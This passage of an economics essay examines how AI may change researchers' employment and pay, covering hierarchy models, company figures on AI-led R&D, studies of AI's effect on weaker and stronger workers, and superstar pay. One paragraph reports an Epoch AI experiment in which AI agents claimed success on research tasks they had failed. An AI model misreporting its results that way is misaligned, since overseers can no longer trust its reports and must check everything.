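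| Regime | Price of computing power | Price of a problem to work on | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce computing power | *z*_AI | 0 | Everyone works. People earn money by saving computing power or by solving what AI can't. |
| Abundant computing power, autonomous AI | 0 | *z*_AI | People who know less than AI lose their jobs. People who know more handle its failures. |
| Abundant computing power, advisory AI | 0 | 0 | Everyone works, all income goes to people, and wages move closer together. |

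The wage table for autonomous AI assumes that computing power is scarce. In that table, the researcher at 0.8 earns 0.82 when AI is at 0.85. If computing power then outgrows the supply of problems, the same researcher earns nothing, a much harsher result than an 8% pay cut, even though neither the researcher nor AI has changed. Running AI is then free, so no employer needs a person who solves fewer problems than AI does.

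But the supply of problems can grow. Garicano supposes that turning a vague need into a task AI can attempt costs *C*, which includes specifying the job, finding the data, verifying the result and making it safe to pay for. AI then solves the task with probability *z*_AI, and a solution is worth 1. If *C* is less than *z*_AI, setting up another task is profitable, and people keep doing it until computing power is scarce again.

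For example, if AI is at 0.85 and a task costs 0.3 to set up, the price of computing power is 0.85 − 0.3 = 0.55. Human time has value again because it can save expensive computing power. If a task costs 0.9 to set up, nobody creates new tasks, and AI takes the existing ones. Better AI makes the condition easier to meet, as long as *C* doesn't rise with it.

Garicano's result that wages are positive doesn't guarantee anyone their present job or salary. It also assumes that each solved problem is worth 1, no matter how many others have been solved, which isn't true of research. If a solution is worth *v* to whoever pays for it, the condition becomes *C* < *v* × *z*_AI, and *v* may be very small.

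### Mathematics and industrial computer science

Mathematics has many problems, but very few people would pay for the solutions. A conjecture takes a few lines to state, and Lean has made many proofs easy to verify, so *C* can be low. But for most theorems, *v* is even lower. Suppose stating and checking a theorem costs 0.05, AI proves it 85% of the time, and a proof is worth 0.03 to a buyer. The expected return is about 0.026, which is less than the 0.05 cost, so no business would set up the task. OpenAI's October release is consistent with this, because the company was demonstrating its technology and nobody was buying the theorems.

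Proving ordinary theorems therefore fits the regime of abundant computing power and autonomous AI fairly well. In Garicano's model, the income in that regime goes to whoever owns the scarce problems. Nobody owns a published conjecture, so in mathematics most of that value would go to the public. The exceptions are problems so hard that the computing power needed to solve them is still expensive, such as Navier–Stokes. A mathematician who can point AI in a better direction on such a problem may save millions of dollars.

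Universities usually pay for posts rather than individual theorems, and those posts combine research with teaching, supervision and judging other people's work. If students and funders insist on a person for those duties, the post belongs in the category where AI only advises, even if AI could do every part of it. Garicano gives the example of radiology, where legal liability is one reason each job still has a person in it.

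Most mathematicians therefore draw their salary from one regime and do their research in the other. Wages in the advisory regime move closer together, so skill at proving theorems would earn a smaller premium. This goes against the prediction of higher pay at the top, but it does not show how many posts there will be, because in the model every post that needs a person is filled, while in practice universities decide how many such posts to fund.

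Industrial computer science looks more like the regime with scarce computing power. A company has its own code, data and customers, and a method that makes its product slightly faster or cheaper to run can be worth money immediately. Success is also often easy to measure, which keeps *C* low. Such companies can keep finding profitable uses for more computing power, so wages should follow the pattern in the first table, and AI's level relative to the researcher matters a great deal. With advanced AI, a mid-ranked industrial researcher would probably keep a job but might lose the work of answering other people's hard questions.

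This applies less well to companies' long-term research. A new complexity bound that isn't tied to a product has about the same small *v* as a theorem in algebra, and a theorist at a company has no teaching duties to justify the job. Mid-ranked theorists in industry may be the most exposed, because they run out of problems that someone will pay to have solved, as mathematicians do, and nothing else in their job requires a person.

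### How much research AI leads now

AI companies have the strongest reasons to make AI autonomous in research, and they have begun to publish figures on their progress. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. People still supervised that work. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so the size of the change is more informative than the exact level.

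*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google DeepMind safety report on one of its models, found that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the code. Both this figure and the previous one can be true, since AI can lead a project in which people adjust most of the individual changes. If each change that needs a person counts as a request for help, 1 − *z* is 0.88, and with *h* = 0.2 one person can support just under six AI workers. Halving the share of changes that need a person would double that number.

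OpenAI's figure is lower than this illustration. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's agents do three days' work for every day that its human researchers do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had what it calls an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

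That division of labour is close to the one in Wick's essay. It is uncomfortable for mid-ranked researchers because companies used to give well-defined tasks of a few days to competent new PhDs.

All these figures come from companies that sell AI. The evaluation organisation METR provided an outside view by examining Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according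 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". In autumn 2026, then, AI still mostly advised on the most valuable industrial research, though it already worked alone on well-defined tasks.

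*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested the gap directly. Leading models were given a complete research project, which was to discover a machine-learning method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the published method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of its performance gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes a problem for anyone hoping to supervise 25 such agents. If AI reports success when it has failed, the supervisor has to check everything, and the limit of 1/*h* applies.

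The experiment used a single target method, which human researchers had already shown to be good enough to publish. Many competent researchers would not have found it either. The experiment shows that AI fell well short of a successful research team in October, but it does not show how AI compared with a mid-ranked researcher given the same project and budget.

AI is also getting better at steering its own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which the company compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. It also reports that the length of task AI could reliably complete alone in METR's tests was doubling about every four months,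 whereas it had previously doubled every seven.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and the two statements may refer to different periods or kinds of progress.

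OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would still work under human supervision. Supervising it would be a solver's job, which in the model goes only to people who know more than the AI they supervise. A mid-ranked researcher's chance of getting such a job therefore depends on which parts of research AI still does badly by then.

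## Whether AI helps weaker or stronger workers more

The forecast assumes that AI widens the gap between the best researchers and the rest. But in the first experiments on AI at work, the weakest workers gained the most. Later studies have had conflicting results, including those on programmers, whose work overlaps with that of many computer scientists.

### The early results

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 453 professionals, including marketers and grant writers, and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. That group wrote faster and better and enjoyed the work more, and the less skilled writers benefited most (described in Steele and Cruz, 2026, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*).

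Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested questions and replies. Leigh (2026) reports in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that productivity rose by 15% on average and by about 30% among less experienced and less skilled agents. With AI, agents with two months' experience in the job performed as well as colleagues with six.

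The assistant had learned from millions of past conversations, including those of the company's best agents. It gave newcomers roughly the replies a good agent would have given. Good agents gained much less because they already knew those replies.

Many other experiments also found that AI helped weaker workers more. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies that compared stronger and weaker workers. AI narrowed the gap in seven, which covered advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving. It widened the gap in investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating.

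None of the ten studies examined researchers, and most experiments on AI use tasks that are much simpler than research. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) call a task complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: the knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how much its parts depend on one another, and how much context it needs. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple tasks. Novices tended to gain more on simple tasks, partly because some people just submitted what AI wrote. The results on complex tasks were mixed. Most research would count as complex, so the seven-to-three tally is weak evidence about research.

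### Where stronger people gained more

*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) tested ChatGPT in a debating competition with 142 university students. After a first round without AI, a random half received 20 minutes of training and could use ChatGPT to prepare for their remaining debates, on questions such as whether the state should set rents. Three expert judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored each recording.

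On average, ChatGPT raised scores by 2.2%, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. But among students who had done well in the first round, those with ChatGPT scored 5.2% higher than those without it. Students in the bottom half did not benefit. ChatGPT did help weaker debaters present their case clearly, but it did not help them with the parts of debating that depend on telling good material from bad.

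Roldán-Monés also describes a trial in Kenya by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, who gave small-business owners AI-generated advice for several months. Owners whose businesses were already doing well benefited more than the others.

The support agents had one customer's question in front of them and could often paste in the suggested reply. The business owners had to decide what to ask about, and then whether the advice suited their business. The debaters had to answer an opponent out loud, so they could not paste in a reply. The owners and debaters therefore had more freedom than the agents to use AI badly. Ide and Talamàs attribute the mixed results to the difference between AI that works alone and AI that only advises, but AI only advised the owners and debaters, and the gap between stronger and weaker performers still grew.

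The debating study's age limits its use as a guide to late 2026. *Management Science* published it in November 2026, but the experiment took place in spring 2023. The students used GPT-3.5, which was then about four months old, and fewer than half had tried ChatGPT before. Better AI produces bad material less often, so the ability to tell good material from bad may matter less.

### The materials-science paper

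For about six months, the best evidence that AI favours top researchers seemed to be *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), a paper by an economics PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It described a large American company that gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing new materials. The company supposedly introduced the tool in three waves and randomly assigned teams to them.

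Toner-Rodgers claimed that scientists with AI discovered 44% more materials. Output supposedly rose by 81% among the top tenth of scientists, while the bottom third gained little. He attributed the gap to judgement, saying that the best scientists tested the promising AI-suggested materials first and others wasted time and money on bad ones.

*The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered the findings, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, called the paper "fantastic", according to Futurism. Acemoglu and another MIT economist, David Autor, later took concerns about the paper's validity to the university, which began a confidential review in early February 2025.

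MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 16, 2025) said the university had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data, or in the truth of the research. MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint site where the student had posted it. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. MIT did not explain what had gone wrong, because privacy law prevents it from disclosing the outcome of the review.

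Losing this paper seriously weakened the case for a widening gap. It had appeared to show one among professional researchers with advanced degrees, under random assignment and in their normal work, and it suggested that the findings might apply to parts of mathematics. It also linked performance to employment, since the company had supposedly fired 3% of its researchers, mostly those with the worst judgement, and hired more than enough people to replace them. Without the paper, the case rests on evidence from debaters, business owners and programmers. Judgement may still plausibly matter more when AI supplies the candidates, but the paper's numbers are worthless as evidence for this.

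### Programmers

The first coding assistants mostly suggested the next few lines of code, and they seem to have helped junior developers more than senior ones. Zheyuan (Kevin) Cui and colleagues studied the introduction of an assistant at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers were more likely to adopt it and gained more from it.

*Intuition to Evidence* (2025) found something similar in a company rollout. Among engineers who used AI heavily, productivity rose by 77% for juniors and 44% for seniors. This is weaker evidence because the company did not assign heavy AI use at random. Productivity fell among light users at every level, so the heavy users may have been doing well anyway. Research by GitClear, reported in LeadDev's *AI doesn't create great developers, it amplifies them* (2026), found that the developers who got the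 most from AI were already top performers.

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2026) reports the opposite result from a much larger dataset. Daniotti and colleagues trained software to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 programmers on GitHub, a site where people share and develop code. They then compared the output of the same American programmers at different times. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of the Python functions in the US data. A programmer who went from no AI to that level made about 3.6% more contributions.

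Daniotti and colleagues found that experienced programmers accounted for the whole increase in output, and that these programmers' output rose by 6.2%. Newcomers used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced programmers, but showed no significant gain in output. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior programmers are quicker to understand AI's code and spot its mistakes.

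These results may not contradict the company studies. Junior employees usually work on tasks that someone else has defined, whereas open-source programmers often choose their own, so AI may help juniors only when the task is already chosen. Daniotti and colleagues also counted contributions without measuring their quality, and their data end in 2024, before autonomous coding agents became common.

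Agents carry out a whole task from a written instruction, so specifying the task well should matter more. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied the agent in Cursor, a code editor. According to Plushcap, organisations merged 39% more sets of code changes after the agent arrived, and experienced developers accepted its code more often. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents* reports that experienced developers were also more likely to plan before asking for code, and that people who planned first accepted more of the results. Higher acceptance suggests that these developers got code closer to what they wanted, though it doesn't prove that they benefited more.

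Even experts may gain little from AI until it is good enough. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range of 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was only 4% less. METR thinks the speed-up could be much higher for the developers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment.

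The most encouraging result for people early in their careers comes from Germany, where Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave AI to some of 673 final-year IT apprentices in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*. On tasks that their training had not covered, apprentices with AI scored 26 to 31 percentage points higher than those without it. AI tended to help most on the tasks that apprentices did worst on without it. But apprentices who knew more about using AI generally gained more, so AI could bring apprentices closer to trained specialists while also widening the differences among apprentices.

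Most of these studies measure what a person produces, not the work it creates for others. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) found that project maintainers have more to review when novices let AI write their code. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), a survey of engineers, found that 73% of team leads handled AI-generated material from colleagues, compared with 50% of others, but the leads reported no more benefit than the others did. Some of the measured gain for juniors may therefore come from extra work by seniors. In terms of the hierarchy model, AI can increase what workers produce while also raising *h*, the time it takes to help them.

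Reviewing also limits the total gain. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed more than 100,000 developers and found that three generations of AI tools together raised coding activity by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. MIT Sloan attributes the difference to later stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and launching apps.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on coding assistants, while a typical study used five. Positive results were more common when researchers asked people for their impressions than when they measured performance objectively.

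Mathematics in autumn 2026 gave an example of each outcome. OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, which a student could have sent just as well as a Fields medalist could. The Riemann proof, however, drew on Alpöge's expertise.

### Why the gap can narrow and then widen

Benzell and Myers offer an explanation that fits many of these results. In their model, a job combines two tasks, and each worker has a skill level at both. AI can do one of the tasks. A worker hands it over only if AI is better at it, so that task's skill level becomes the higher of the worker's and AI's. In the simplest version, output is

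*Y* = √(*L*₁ × *L*₂),

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the skill levels at the two tasks.

Suppose the tasks are proving theorems and judging which results matter. A strong researcher's skill is 9 at both, an ordinary researcher's is 4 at both, and AI can only prove theorems.

| AI's skill at proving | Ordinary researcher's output | Strong researcher's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2.25 |
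| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 1.5 |

At first only the ordinary researcher uses AI, and the gap between the ordinary and the strong researcher shrinks. Once AI is better than the strong researcher too, both use it, and the gap widens because the strong researcher's better judgement lets them gain more from each improvement. Whether an experiment finds that AI narrows or widens the gap would therefore depend on when it is run. This could explain why weak assistants helped junior programmers most and experts began to benefit later, though the studies of programmers differ in too many other ways to test it.

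Whether the gap reopens depends on the measure. The difference in output ends up larger than before AI, but the ratio stays at 1.5. The ratio rises again only if the tasks are harder to substitute for each other, so that poor judgement limits output however good the proofs are. With *Y* = 2/(1/*L*₁ + 1/*L*₂), another case of the same model, the ratio falls from 2.25 to about 1.6 when AI's skill is 9, then rises to 2 when it is 36. The software results suggest that research may be closer to this second case, because huge gains in writing code did little for the stages that people still had to do.

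The example also assumes that whoever is better at proving is better at judging. If not, AI can reverse who produces more. Without AI, a technician with 16 at proving and 4 at judging produces 8, while a colleague with 4 at proving and 9 at judging produces 6. When AI's skill at proving reaches 16, the technician still produces 8 but the colleague produces 12.

Benzell and Myers show that it can be common for people within an organisation to be strong in one skill and weak in the other, even if the two skills go together in the population. For instance, a department that hires everyone to the same overall standard will tend to employ people who make up for weakness in one skill with strength in the other. This is more hopeful than the forecast for mid-ranked researchers, some of whom have good judgement but have been held back by weak technique, though it is bad news for people whose reputation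 rests on technique alone.

The model assumes that people know when AI is better than they are. In practice they often don't, and in some experiments, including the Kenyan one, some participants did worse with AI than without it.

### From performance to hiring

Even if every study had found that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers, mid-ranked researchers could still lose their jobs, because the experiments measure how much a person produces, not how much demand there is for that work.

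For example, suppose a company wants 120 experiments a year. A strong researcher can run 12 and an ordinary one 6, so the company needs either 10 strong researchers or 20 ordinary ones. AI then raises their output to 24 and 20. The ordinary researcher, who used to produce half as much as the strong one, now produces five-sixths as much. But the company now needs only 5 strong researchers or 6 ordinary ones. To keep 20 ordinary researchers busy, it would need to want 400 experiments a year, more than three times as many as before.

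Levelling of this kind would make the predicted rise in pay at the top less likely, because a strong researcher would then be worth only a fifth more than an ordinary one. The predicted fall in the number of middle posts could still happen. The effect on the bar is less clear, because more people could do the task well enough to qualify, but they may be competing for fewer jobs.

AI can improve freelancers' work while demand for it falls. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, AI made weaker writers better. But studies of online freelance markets reviewed by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%. Steele and Cruz cite another estimate, a fall of about 21% in freelance postings for writing and programming. A client who can get acceptable text from ChatGPT doesn't need to hire a weaker writer, even one whose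 work has improved with AI.

Demand for novices also fell in freelance work where AI complements people. This fits the forecast better, since clients seem to have wanted AI and an experienced person together. But the same change would take longer to reach academic jobs, because universities commit to posts for years, while freelance clients can stop hiring at any time. Payroll studies provide more direct evidence on regular employment.

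AI's effect on pay also depends on which part of a job it takes over. Steele and Cruz summarise work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that automating an occupation's expert tasks opens it to more people but lowers wages, while automating its inexpert tasks does the reverse. Formatting a paper is inexpert work for a mathematician, so AI that does only this should make the remaining work more specialised and better paid. Proving theorems is expert work, so AI that does it could let more people produce new mathematics while reducing what each can earn from it.

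Employers may then pay for the ability to direct AI and catch its mistakes, but when AI levels workers' performance, that performance is a poor sign of this ability. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants data science tasks outside their skills. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it, but lower than expert data scientists. Afterwards, without ChatGPT, they were no better at answering technical questions.

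Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps*, found the same with general education. AI cut the performance gap between more and less educated people from 0.548 to 0.139 standard deviations, but a gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI. A hiring committee that looks only at AI-assisted work could easily confuse a more educated candidate with a less educated one.

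Relying on AI may even weaken the skill that employers want. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, mostly on arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. These were short exercises, whereas a research mathematician may spend months on one problem.

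How people use AI seems to affect how much they learn. In a randomised trial with 52 developers, described in Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), AI lowered scores on a test of understanding, except among those who asked it for explanations instead of handing over the work. The German apprentices also understood their tasks as well with AI as without it, at least immediately afterwards. A junior researcher can therefore use AI and still learn to judge its work well, but asking for explanations is slower than letting AI do everything, and an employer who measures only output will see the delay but not the learning.

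## Why the best researchers can earn far more than good ones

Even if AI leaves a strong researcher only slightly more productive than an ordinary one, the strong researcher could still earn many times as much. In a 1981 article, the economist Sherwin Rosen explained this superstar effect, a very large difference in pay between people of similar talent. The effect depends on how much money is at stake in one person's work as well as on how good that person is.

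### Rosen's two conditions

According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*, Rosen wanted to explain why top performers earn far more than second-tier ones, though most of their audience could hardly tell them apart. He argued that this happens when several mediocre performers can't replace one excellent performer and one person's work can serve a very large market. For example, a singer puts the same effort into a recording whether a thousand people buy it or ten million.

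In research, project size has the same effect as audience size. Suppose a researcher's choice of method adds 5% to a project's value. That is worth $50,000 on a $1 million project and $5 million on a $100 million one, even though the researcher's skill is the same.

The researcher may not be able to demand the whole $5 million. If someone else would add 4% instead of 5%, the owner of the $100 million project gains $1 million by hiring the better researcher, and so will pay at most $1 million more. The actual premium depends on who else is bidding. If the next-largest project is worth $10 million, its owner would offer at most $100,000 extra, and the owner of the larger project only has to beat that. If the owners of two $100 million projects want the same person, they could bid the premium up to about $1 million.

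All this assumes that the owner can't hire two people at 4% and get 8%. If contributions added up like this, nobody would pay the better researcher more than 1.25 times as much as the other.

Researchers' contributions to some tasks add up. Two competent people can run twice as many experiments as one, or speed up two separate parts of a program. But a project can usually follow only one main direction at a time, and two poor choices of direction don't combine into a good one. This supports the forecast that the best researchers will pull further ahead of the rest. If AI takes over the tasks where more people can make up for less talent, people will be left with tasks like choosing a direction, where adding people doesn't make up for it.

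### What television did to entertainers

Rosen's theory went without a direct test for decades. In *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, Koenig (2023) tested it directly using the spread of American television in the 1940s and 1950s.

Koenig's version of the theory matches performers with theatres. A theatre of size *s* that hires a performer of talent *t* earns

*Y* = π × (*s* × *t*)^(1/φ),

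where π is the price of entertainment and φ (the Greek letter phi) measures how hard it is to make money from a bigger show. The best performers go to the largest theatres, because talent is worth most there. Compare two theatres, one of which is 100 times as large as the other and has a performer twice as talented. If φ is 2, the larger theatre earns about 14 times as much. If φ falls to 1, it earns 200 times as much, with the same two performers.

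Television lowered φ, which the theory predicts will create more extremely high incomes, with the largest gains at the very top. The stars' extra output also pushes down the price of entertainment, so the weakest performers no longer earn enough to stay, and it takes more talent to remain in the profession.

These are close to the predictions about researchers' pay and the hiring bar. The prediction of fewer middle posts also assumes that demand is sufficiently inelastic, meaning that customers don't buy much more when the price falls. Koenig shows in the mathematical appendix that mid-paid jobs decline only under this condition. If customers do buy much more, there can be enough work for the stars and for everyone else.

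#### The experiment

Before television, successful entertainers typically played to live audiences of a few hundred people. Television audiences were about ten times as large. Early stations had to film most shows live near the transmitter, so a new station gave local actors, musicians, dancers and athletes a bigger audience.

Stations opened at different times in different places. The US government set the order in advance, using characteristics such as population, so the timing did not depend on how well a place's entertainers were doing that year. Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 to compare 722 local labour markets before and after stations arrived.

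Each additional local station raised the share of entertainers who earned enough to be in the top 1% of all Americans by 4.14 percentage points, an increase of 92%. Pay at the 99th percentile of local entertainers rose by about 20%, with a plausible range of 5% to 35%. The share of local entertainment income that went to the top 10% of entertainers rose by about 26%, while the share that went to the top 1% rose by 57% and the share that went to the top 0.1% almost doubled.

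Entertainers who weren't stars lost out. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, entertainment jobs fell by roughly 13%, with the heaviest losses among middle-income jobs. Koenig measured the fall in jobs wherever people could receive a television signal, including places without a station of their own. Entertainers in those places could lose work to stars in another town without having a chance to become stars themselves.

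Two historical accidents make it unlikely that something other than television caused these changes. In 1948, the regulator discovered an error in its model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. During that time, top entertainers' incomes did not grow in the places that had been next in line for a licence. After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, stations could broadcast shows recorded anywhere, so filming moved to national centres. By 1970, the places that had once had local filming no longer had unusually many highly paid entertainers.

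Korla Pandit, an organist with a show on a Los Angeles station, won a local magazine's poll for the personality most deserving of national recognition. He never got that recognition, and by the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at mall openings. He was as talented as before, but the large audiences had gone to someone else.

#### Who gained, and where

Television mostly rewarded people who were already successful. Koenig found 59 of the television stars of 1949 in the 1940 census, and roughly 60% of them had been in the top tenth of earners before television. AI may change the ranking of researchers more than television changed the ranking of entertainers, since it can let someone with good judgement overtake someone with stronger technical skills.

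Top pay also rose only where employers competed. Koenig found almost no growth in top incomes in places with a single station. Where several stations competed, the share of entertainers among the country's top earners rose by nearly ten percentage points, though this estimate is imprecise. A larger audience makes a star more valuable, but a lone employer can keep most of that value. The same would be true if there were only one $100 million project instead of two.

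### When AI raises the premium and when it removes it

AI can extend a researcher's reach, as television did for entertainers. A person who decides how to spend a large computing budget, or what a team of AI agents should work on, affects much more output than someone who works alone. At OpenAI, agents already do more work than the human researchers who direct them. If that gap keeps growing, each decision about what the agents work on will matter more.

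But unlike television, which only carried performances, AI can also perform. If it judges as well as the best researcher, it is a perfect substitute for that researcher. The table below shows how much more the 5% researcher adds than the next-best option.

| Project's value | Next best is a person who adds 4% | Next best is AI that adds 4.9% | Next best is AI that adds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
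| $100 million | $1 million | $100,000 | $0 |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $1 million | $0 |

The premium is the researcher's lead multiplied by the size of the project. If the lead shrinks to a tenth of its size while projects grow tenfold, the premium stays at $1 million. The best researchers' pay can therefore hold steady, or even rise, while AI is rapidly catching up with them. Once the lead reaches zero, the premium disappears, however large the project.

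AI that replaces only ordinary researchers can also reduce what the best can earn. Suppose a researcher who adds 4% to the value of a $100 million project costs $150,000. The owner would then pay up to $1.15 million for one who adds 5%, because the better researcher adds $1 million more in value and saves the $150,000 cost of the other. If AI can add the same 4% almost free, that saving disappears and the limit falls to about $1 million. The best researcher gains only if projects grow or if the researcher and AI together produce more than either could alone.

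Academic mathematics only partly meets Rosen's conditions. Anyone in the world can use a theorem, but its author can't charge for it and gains at most prizes and a better job. The superstar effect in pay should be much stronger in companies, where an improved method can raise the value of a product with millions of users.

### What AI researchers earn

In research, superstar pay is most likely to be found among the people who build AI. In June 2025, Meta was reportedly offering some highly experienced AI researchers seven- and eight-figure salaries (Sternlicht, 2025, *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*). One University of Chicago PhD student with no professional experience dropped out to accept a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, TikTok's owner. PhDs in corporate research could earn up to five times the average professor's salary of $155,000.

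Offers like these make headlines because they are unusual. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) gives a much broader picture. It follows 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021 by matching published papers with US Census Bureau employment records.

In industry, the threshold for the top 1% of earners rose from $595,000 to about $1.9 million over those years, in 2015 dollars. In universities, it rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap between the two grew roughly fivefold, while the same gap among scientists in general grew 75%. The real gap may be larger, because the records exclude unexercised stock options.

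Pay also became more unequal within industry. Between 2001–2010 and 2011–2021, men's average earnings rose by about 32%, while top-earning men's earnings rose by about 81%. Women earned less throughout, and the gap widened among top earners. In universities, average pay for AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation, but Akcigit and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a growing number of PhD students and adjunct staff in the data.

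Top pay rose as it had in television, but this time the number of jobs did not fall. Industry employed about 7,500 AI researchers in the first decade and about 18,000 in the second. Companies wanted so much more AI research that the stars' gains did not come at the expense of everyone else, which Koenig's model allows when demand is elastic. A mid-ranked AI researcher had better prospects in 2021 than in 2001, and top pay had more than tripled.

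### Where the talent went

The largest companies attracted a growing share of new PhDs. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) examined the careers of about 150,000 people who had published in computer science, including where PhD graduates were working three years after finishing.

| Job three years after a computer science PhD | Class of 2005 | Class of 2020 |
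|---|---|---|
| One of the six largest technology companies | 5% | 11% |
| Any job in industry | 39% | 53% |
| Tenure-track post | 26% | 15% |

The six companies are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. The figures exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the most selective employers.

The lower tenure-track share doesn't show that universities raised the bar. More graduates may have been competing for each post, or good candidates may have preferred industry, which would make it easier for the others to get a post. The shift was, if anything, slightly sharper among graduates of the top 50 departments, who normally have the best chance of an academic job. This suggests that at least some of them left by choice.

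Hiring also became more concentrated among companies. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, tracked people leaving AI-related jobs for other companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10% of companies that hired the most of these people hired 55.8% of them in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Li and colleagues identified AI jobs by keywords, so many of these workers were probably engineers or other non-research staff.

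When a few companies do most of the hiring, they can hold pay down, as happened in towns with one television station. Two of Li and colleagues' findings suggest that hiring of AI workers was not yet concentrated enough to do this. First, hiring outside AI was even more concentrated, with about 83% done by the top tenth of companies. Second, the leading employers of AI workers changed more often. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of the companies at the centre of the AI network were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network for other jobs. Leading companies that have to defend their position have a reason to offer higher pay to attract workers.

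Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue in a working paper that large companies sometimes hire top AI researchers mainly to keep them away from rivals. The International Center for Law & Economics discusses the paper in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, which introduces it with Ronald Coase's warning that economists tend to look for a monopoly explanation when they don't understand a business practice. If Wu and Qian are right, though, a very high salary may reflect the damage a researcher could do at a rival more than what the researcher will produce.

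### How employers decide who is good

Rosen's theory assumes that everyone knows who the best people are. Employers of researchers have to guess, and they rely heavily on publications.

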